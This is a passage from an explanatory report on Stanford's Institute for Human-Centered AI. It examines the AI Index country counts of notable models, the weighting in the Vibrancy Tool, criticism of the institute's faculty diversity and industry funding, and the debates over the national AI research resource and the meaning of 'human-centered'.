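| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
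| All models | 95 | 102 |

In ten weeks, the American count for a year that had already ended rose by nine and South Korea's by three, but the total rose by only seven. Epoch probably also assigned countries to models already on its list, because the new models alone would need authors in two or three countries each, on average, to explain the country figures.

The main comparison did not change, with the United States having about 1.7 times as many models as China in both versions. Smaller differences are less reliable. The revised edition still states that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. That was true of the February list, but the revised edition's charts show 98 models for 2024 and 102 for 2025. HAI did correct the chapter's comparison for the water used to run OpenAI's GPT-4o model, changing it from the drinking water needs of 12 million people to those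 of 1.2 million.

The count is also not a census of all AI models, as the Index's editors point out. It gives a model used by millions of people the same weight as one known only to specialists. It may miss models that companies keep private, and the latest year is likely to be the least complete because citations take time to accumulate. The figure is best read as a rough measure of where prominent models come from. Even then, the national totals depend heavily on a few companies: OpenAI and Google, two of the Index's funders, together produced 34 of the 102 models.

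### The Vibrancy Tool and its weights

HAI combines many such indicators in its Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website that ranks 36 countries. The tool scores each indicator from 0 for the last country to 100 for the leading one, then takes a weighted average. HAI supplies default weights, which users can change.

A simplified example with two indicators shows how much the weights can do. American companies received $285.9 billion in private AI investment in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China. If the lowest country received almost nothing, the United States would score 100 and China about 4. China leads in research publications, so it would score 100 there. Suppose the United States scored 50. (That number is invented for the example.)

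With equal weights, the United States leads China by 75 points to 52. If investment counts for a quarter and publications for three quarters, China leads by 76 to about 63. China leads whenever the weight on investment is below roughly 34%. The real tool has many more indicators, so each weight matters less. But countries in the middle of the table can have similar scores, and a modest change in the weights may reorder them.

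The scale also affects the result. The United States is so far ahead on private investment that every other country scores close to zero, so the indicator does little to separate them. The Index's editors add that private figures probably understate China's spending, since they leave out money from government funds. Dividing by population would change the results again. South Korea has the most AI patents per person, while Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person.

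## Criticism of the institute's framing and its ties to industry

HAI drew public criticism within three days of opening. At the launch, Li told an audience of more than 900 that "the creators of AI need to represent humanity," according to Stanford HAI (2019). She said this required diversity of gender, age, ethnicity, culture and academic discipline. On March 21 the cybersecurity executive Chad Loder checked the institute's website and found 121 faculty members, none of them Black, according to his tweet, which Packt Hub reproduced.

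### The faculty list

After a Gizmodo reporter asked Stanford about the list, HAI added Juliana Bidadanure, a philosopher who had spoken at the opening event. The reporter was still writing *Stanford’s New Institute to Ensure AI Is ‘Representative of Humanity’* at the time. Gizmodo counted 72 white men among 114 people, or 63%. Quartz's *Stanford’s new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech’s biggest problems* counted more than 100 people who appeared white out of 121. Both counts are rough because outsiders were judging race and the totals differ. The list also left out many of the 200 faculty members Stanford said were taking part.

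HAI did not dispute the criticism. It told Gizmodo that "we're not where we should be" and pointed to its plan to hire 20 faculty members, its seed grants, and its partnership with AI4All, a nonprofit that brings students from underrepresented groups into the field. It told Quartz that the problem would "take years to fix."

HAI's faculty list included few women or people of color, but the cause probably lies mostly outside the institute. HAI drew the list from professors whom Stanford's departments had already hired, and Quartz also found few women or people of color in powerful academic roles at Carnegie Mellon, Illinois and MIT. Still, HAI had publicly promised to represent humanity, which few computer science departments had done.

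HAI had the most control over new hires, but its reports identify only about five outside appointments, not 20. That left it much less room to change the faculty than its reply suggested. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, brought up the founding faculty again at an HAI workshop in August 2021, though she found the workshop more inclusive. A new count, made on the same basis as Loder's, would be needed to show how far the faculty has changed since.

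### How company money could tilt research

The argument about industry funding doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. It has three premises:

1. Companies that pay for AI research have an interest in how governments regulate AI.
2. Their money affects which researchers thrive and which questions they study.
3. Policy advice draws on whatever research exists.

If all three hold, the advice may tilt toward the companies even when every paper is honest.

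The first premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the second. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could work through "industrial selection", in which a company finds researchers whose views already suit it and funds them without interfering in their work. As an invented example, suppose ten researchers study a product's harms. Five blame its design, five blame its users, and each publishes two papers a year. If the company gives the second group enough money to publish four papers each, two-thirds of the new papers will blame users, even though nobody has changed their mind. The funded researchers may then win promotions and train students, so the effect can outlast the grant.

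HAI's corporate members get a yearly research fund for work that matches their own priorities, so they have a say in some of the topics. HAI says that no outside entity sets its research agenda. Both can be true, because a company can choose among projects that professors already want to do without directing the rest of the institute. But through industrial selection, companies can influence research just by choosing which of those projects to fund.

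### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known attempt to measure these ties, covers 267 tenure-track research professors, excluding retired ones, listed by the computer science departments at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla searched the professors' personal websites and CVs for any award or grant from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They counted any professor who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020 as working on the subject.

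| Group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, of those known | Funded, of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |
| Stanford computer science | 20 | 16 | 25 | 56% | 33% |

Because it is unknown whether 118 of the professors had company funding, the true share for all four departments could be anywhere from 29%, if none of them had it, to 73%, if all of them did. At Stanford the range is 33% to 74%. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs at these companies and support during graduate school, the share with some financial tie rose to 84% of professors with known histories, and to 32 of 33 in AI ethics.

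The ethics researchers were no more likely than other AI researchers to have company grants. That counts against the idea that companies singled out their potential critics, at least in these departments. It fits a simpler explanation, that companies fund AI research generally and many people who write about AI ethics are AI researchers.

None of these figures shows bias, because the study did not compare what funded and unfunded professors concluded, and it counted a single small award from years earlier the same as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove that companies intended to influence anyone, and they don't question individual researchers' integrity. Their title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit friendly scientists, but they note that the companies' motives became known only through litigation. Mohamed Abdalla wrote this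 sharply critical paper even though he had interned at Google and received money from an institute that got about a third of its funding from industry.

The sample also covers one Stanford department, not HAI, whose researchers include lawyers, doctors and philosophers. The data end in 2020, before most of HAI's corporate programs reached their later size.

### Newer studies

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) uses a much narrower measure, based on companies named in the acknowledgments of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, about 10% of the papers acknowledged industry funding, while 51% acknowledged public or nonprofit funding. The industry share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022.

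These results are compatible with the Grey Hoodie figures, because a professor who has received one Google award may write dozens of papers without company money. Acknowledgments also leave out free computing and past employment, so 10% is a minimum. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Companies may pick strong researchers, or their computing power may help researchers produce better papers. Citation counts alone can't distinguish those explanations from undue influence.

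*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether funding changes the questions researchers ask. It covers 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but readers could learn of a tie from only 20% of the articles. Authors with ties were more common in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work.

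Industrial selection would produce that result, but it could also arise if researchers who study platform design refuse company money. The study makes the second premise more plausible, but it does not show that the same thing has happened at Stanford, because it covers neither AI in general nor HAI. It also gives a reason to doubt voluntary disclosure. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public funding records and found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

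*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar difference in topics in AI safety, with corporate research concentrating on testing and aligning models before release and paying less attention to problems after release, such as bias. The finding covers research by companies, though, which have obvious reasons to study their own unreleased models.

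### Evidence against capture

HAI's researchers criticize the industry that helps pay for the institute. They help produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers of foundation models (large AI models that can be adapted to many uses) on how much they disclose. In December 2025 HAI published an article, "Transparency in AI is on the Decline". Its summary in Stanford HAI's *All Work Published on Foundation Models* says that "the AI industry is withholding key information." In Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), the institute's center for studying these models answered its critics and called for less concentration of power in big technology companies.

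Individual fellows also speak freely. Michele Elam, a literary scholar and HAI senior fellow, told Srinivasan (2026) in an interview that "the coercion of tech in shaping your decisions is often invisible". Srinivasan's student opinion piece, *Saying hi to HAI*, praises HAI for "cutting out the corporate middleman", which is hard to reconcile with HAI's corporate memberships.

These examples are strong evidence against the claim that funders can veto HAI's work. They are weaker evidence against industrial selection, which would make critical projects rarer but not eliminate them. A better test would compare the topics and conclusions of HAI projects with and without company money. HAI makes this harder by naming donors without giving amounts. Abdalla and Abdalla recommended that every researcher post complete funding information online and that universities publish their position on company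 grants to individual professors.

### Li, World Labs and policy advice

Li co-founded the AI company World Labs, and Percy Liang of HAI's foundation model center co-founded Together.ai. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article they wrote with 15 others, argued that lawmakers should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the people who wrote a document for policymakers, including Li and Liang, had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 the document's authors added a note saying that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", but it did not name those authors or the companies. This is some of the most direct evidence in the dispute, because it concerns a specific policy document and two of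 HAI's leading researchers. It shows a failure of disclosure, but not that Li or Liang took the document's position because of their companies. Most of the other authors, for whom Casper and colleagues list no such ties, took the same position.

Casper and colleagues also object to the position itself. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, so a government that waits for proof may never get it. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. The authors want governments to start with rules that produce evidence.

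Newsom appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, then chose Li to help lead the group advising him on what to do instead. She therefore had a part in designing rules for an industry in which she had a company. But the disclosures and incident reports the group recommended would give regulators the kind of information Casper and colleagues want them to seek first. A group working mainly to protect AI companies would probably have recommended less.

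### Who gains from the national resource

HAI's campaign for the NAIRR met a different objection, that the plan would enrich the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two organizations that study AI's social effects, made this case to the federal task force on October 1 of that year. They argued that only the large cloud companies could supply enough computing in the short or medium term, so the government would have to rent it from them. Researchers would then build their work around the companies' software. The two organizations concluded that public money would strengthen a few dominant firms and make them harder to regulate.

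Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, said the plan for a National AI Research Resource would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" unless the government fundamentally changed it (FedScoop, *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*). Her paper *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argues more broadly that the tech industry's dominance of AI research leaves critical researchers in a precarious position.

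AI Now and Data & Society had good reason to expect the government to rent computing power rather than build its own facility. They quoted Etchemendy telling *Science* that building something like a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would be obsolete within a few years. They also thought HAI defined AI research too narrowly. Historians, anthropologists and community groups who study AI's harms often need salaries more than computing time, so they proposed scholarships, fellowships and more money for neglected fields.

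Daniel Ho, Jennifer King and Russell Wald of HAI and the Stanford student Christopher Wan replied in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill. They answered the worry about concentrated power by writing, "We're already there." They said new AI PhDs were twice as likely to join companies as universities, and that the imbalance would grow without public computing. They expected the public computing resource to help people outside computer science, including humanists, build and audit AI systems.

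They proposed buying commercial cloud credits at first while the government built its own computing systems for the long term. They noted that many universities had found commercial services three to eight times as expensive as building their own systems. The proposal departed from Etchemendy's position and accepted some of the critics' arguments. Whether it answers their other arguments depends on the government building those systems, since a program that stopped at credits would look much like the one Whittaker described.

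The NAIRR pilot, which opened in 2024, does not fully fit either side's account. NSF lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among its partners, but the big suppliers also contributed resources. NVIDIA gave $30 million and Microsoft $20 million in computing credits, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*, so "subsidy" describes the arrangement poorly. The concern about dependence is more plausible, because $24 million of NVIDIA's contribution was computing on its own platform with its own AI tools, and researchers who learn those tools may keep using them. Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, was still skeptical that April, in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

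The new operations center weakens the objection a little further because two public universities run it (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). One of them runs its share from a supercomputer center, the kind of facility Etchemendy had advised against building. HAI has received cloud credits from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but AI Now and Data & Society presented no evidence that any company had influenced the institute's proposal.

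### What "human-centered" rules out

In a later press release, Stanford HAI described its aim as it had at the launch, in terms of human impact, human intelligence and augmentation. Almost any developer could promise to consider human impact, since no company claims to be indifferent to its products' effects. Taking inspiration from human intelligence is an approach to research and does not limit what anyone may build.

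"Augment, not replace" is more specific, since it would seem to exclude a product whose purpose is to do someone's job. But many products are harder to classify. If software lets one radiologist read as many scans as two used to, and the hospital lets the other go, the software has augmented one radiologist and replaced the other. HAI's wording leaves unclear whether to judge the tool by its effect on a task, a worker or a profession. The phrase is useful for raising questions about a product, but two people who applied it as a standard could not expect to agree.

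In 2019, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture, told Quartz that the "movement for human-centric AI" had appeared only once AI's problems began to cost Silicon Valley money. She feared that it would erase the women, especially women of color, who had raised the same problems years earlier. Her criticism applies to the whole industry. Accenture later became one of HAI's industry funders.

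A similar argument broke out over the term "foundation model", which HAI's researchers introduced in 2021. Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported that some AI experts objected to the center's framing. The center replied that a foundation can be shaky and that the name makes flaws in these models more serious, because so many other systems rest on them. It conceded that a new name might obscure earlier criticism of large language models. It also wrote that the development of foundation models "generally fails to center people", so HAI's researchers have used "human-centered" as a standard that existing developers do not meet. But they applied it there to a whole field, and the criticism would mean more if HAI said which systems fail and why.

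The definition gives little guidance on catastrophic risk. Its wording doesn't exclude such risks, since a disaster that killed millions would be a human impact, but it doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be before a developer should stop, or how to weigh a small chance of one against large everyday benefits. The principle of augmentation can even favor harmful uses, since a system that helps a malicious expert design a weapon augments a human being.

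Demanding strong evidence also makes it harder to prepare for harms that have no precedent. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Someone who judges AI by its observed effects on people will tend to notice lost jobs and biased decisions before a kind of harm that has never happened. Governments can also make the opposite mistake and restrict useful technology over dangers that never arrive, which is why the 2024 article called for a high standard of proof for far-reaching rules.

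HAI has recently focused mostly on nearer-term concerns. Stanford HAI's *AI's Future Is Still a Choice* summarized the institute's fall 2026 conference as being about how decisions on "governance, work, and education" could spread AI's benefits. Two days earlier, HAI had announced $3.5 million in Hoffman-Yee grants for seven teams in medicine, science, law and education. The institute has not ignored catastrophic risk, since governance can include it and Stanford's Center on AI Safety is among HAI's centers. But someone who thinks preventing a catastrophe should come first would not find that priority in HAI's definition of human-centered AI.
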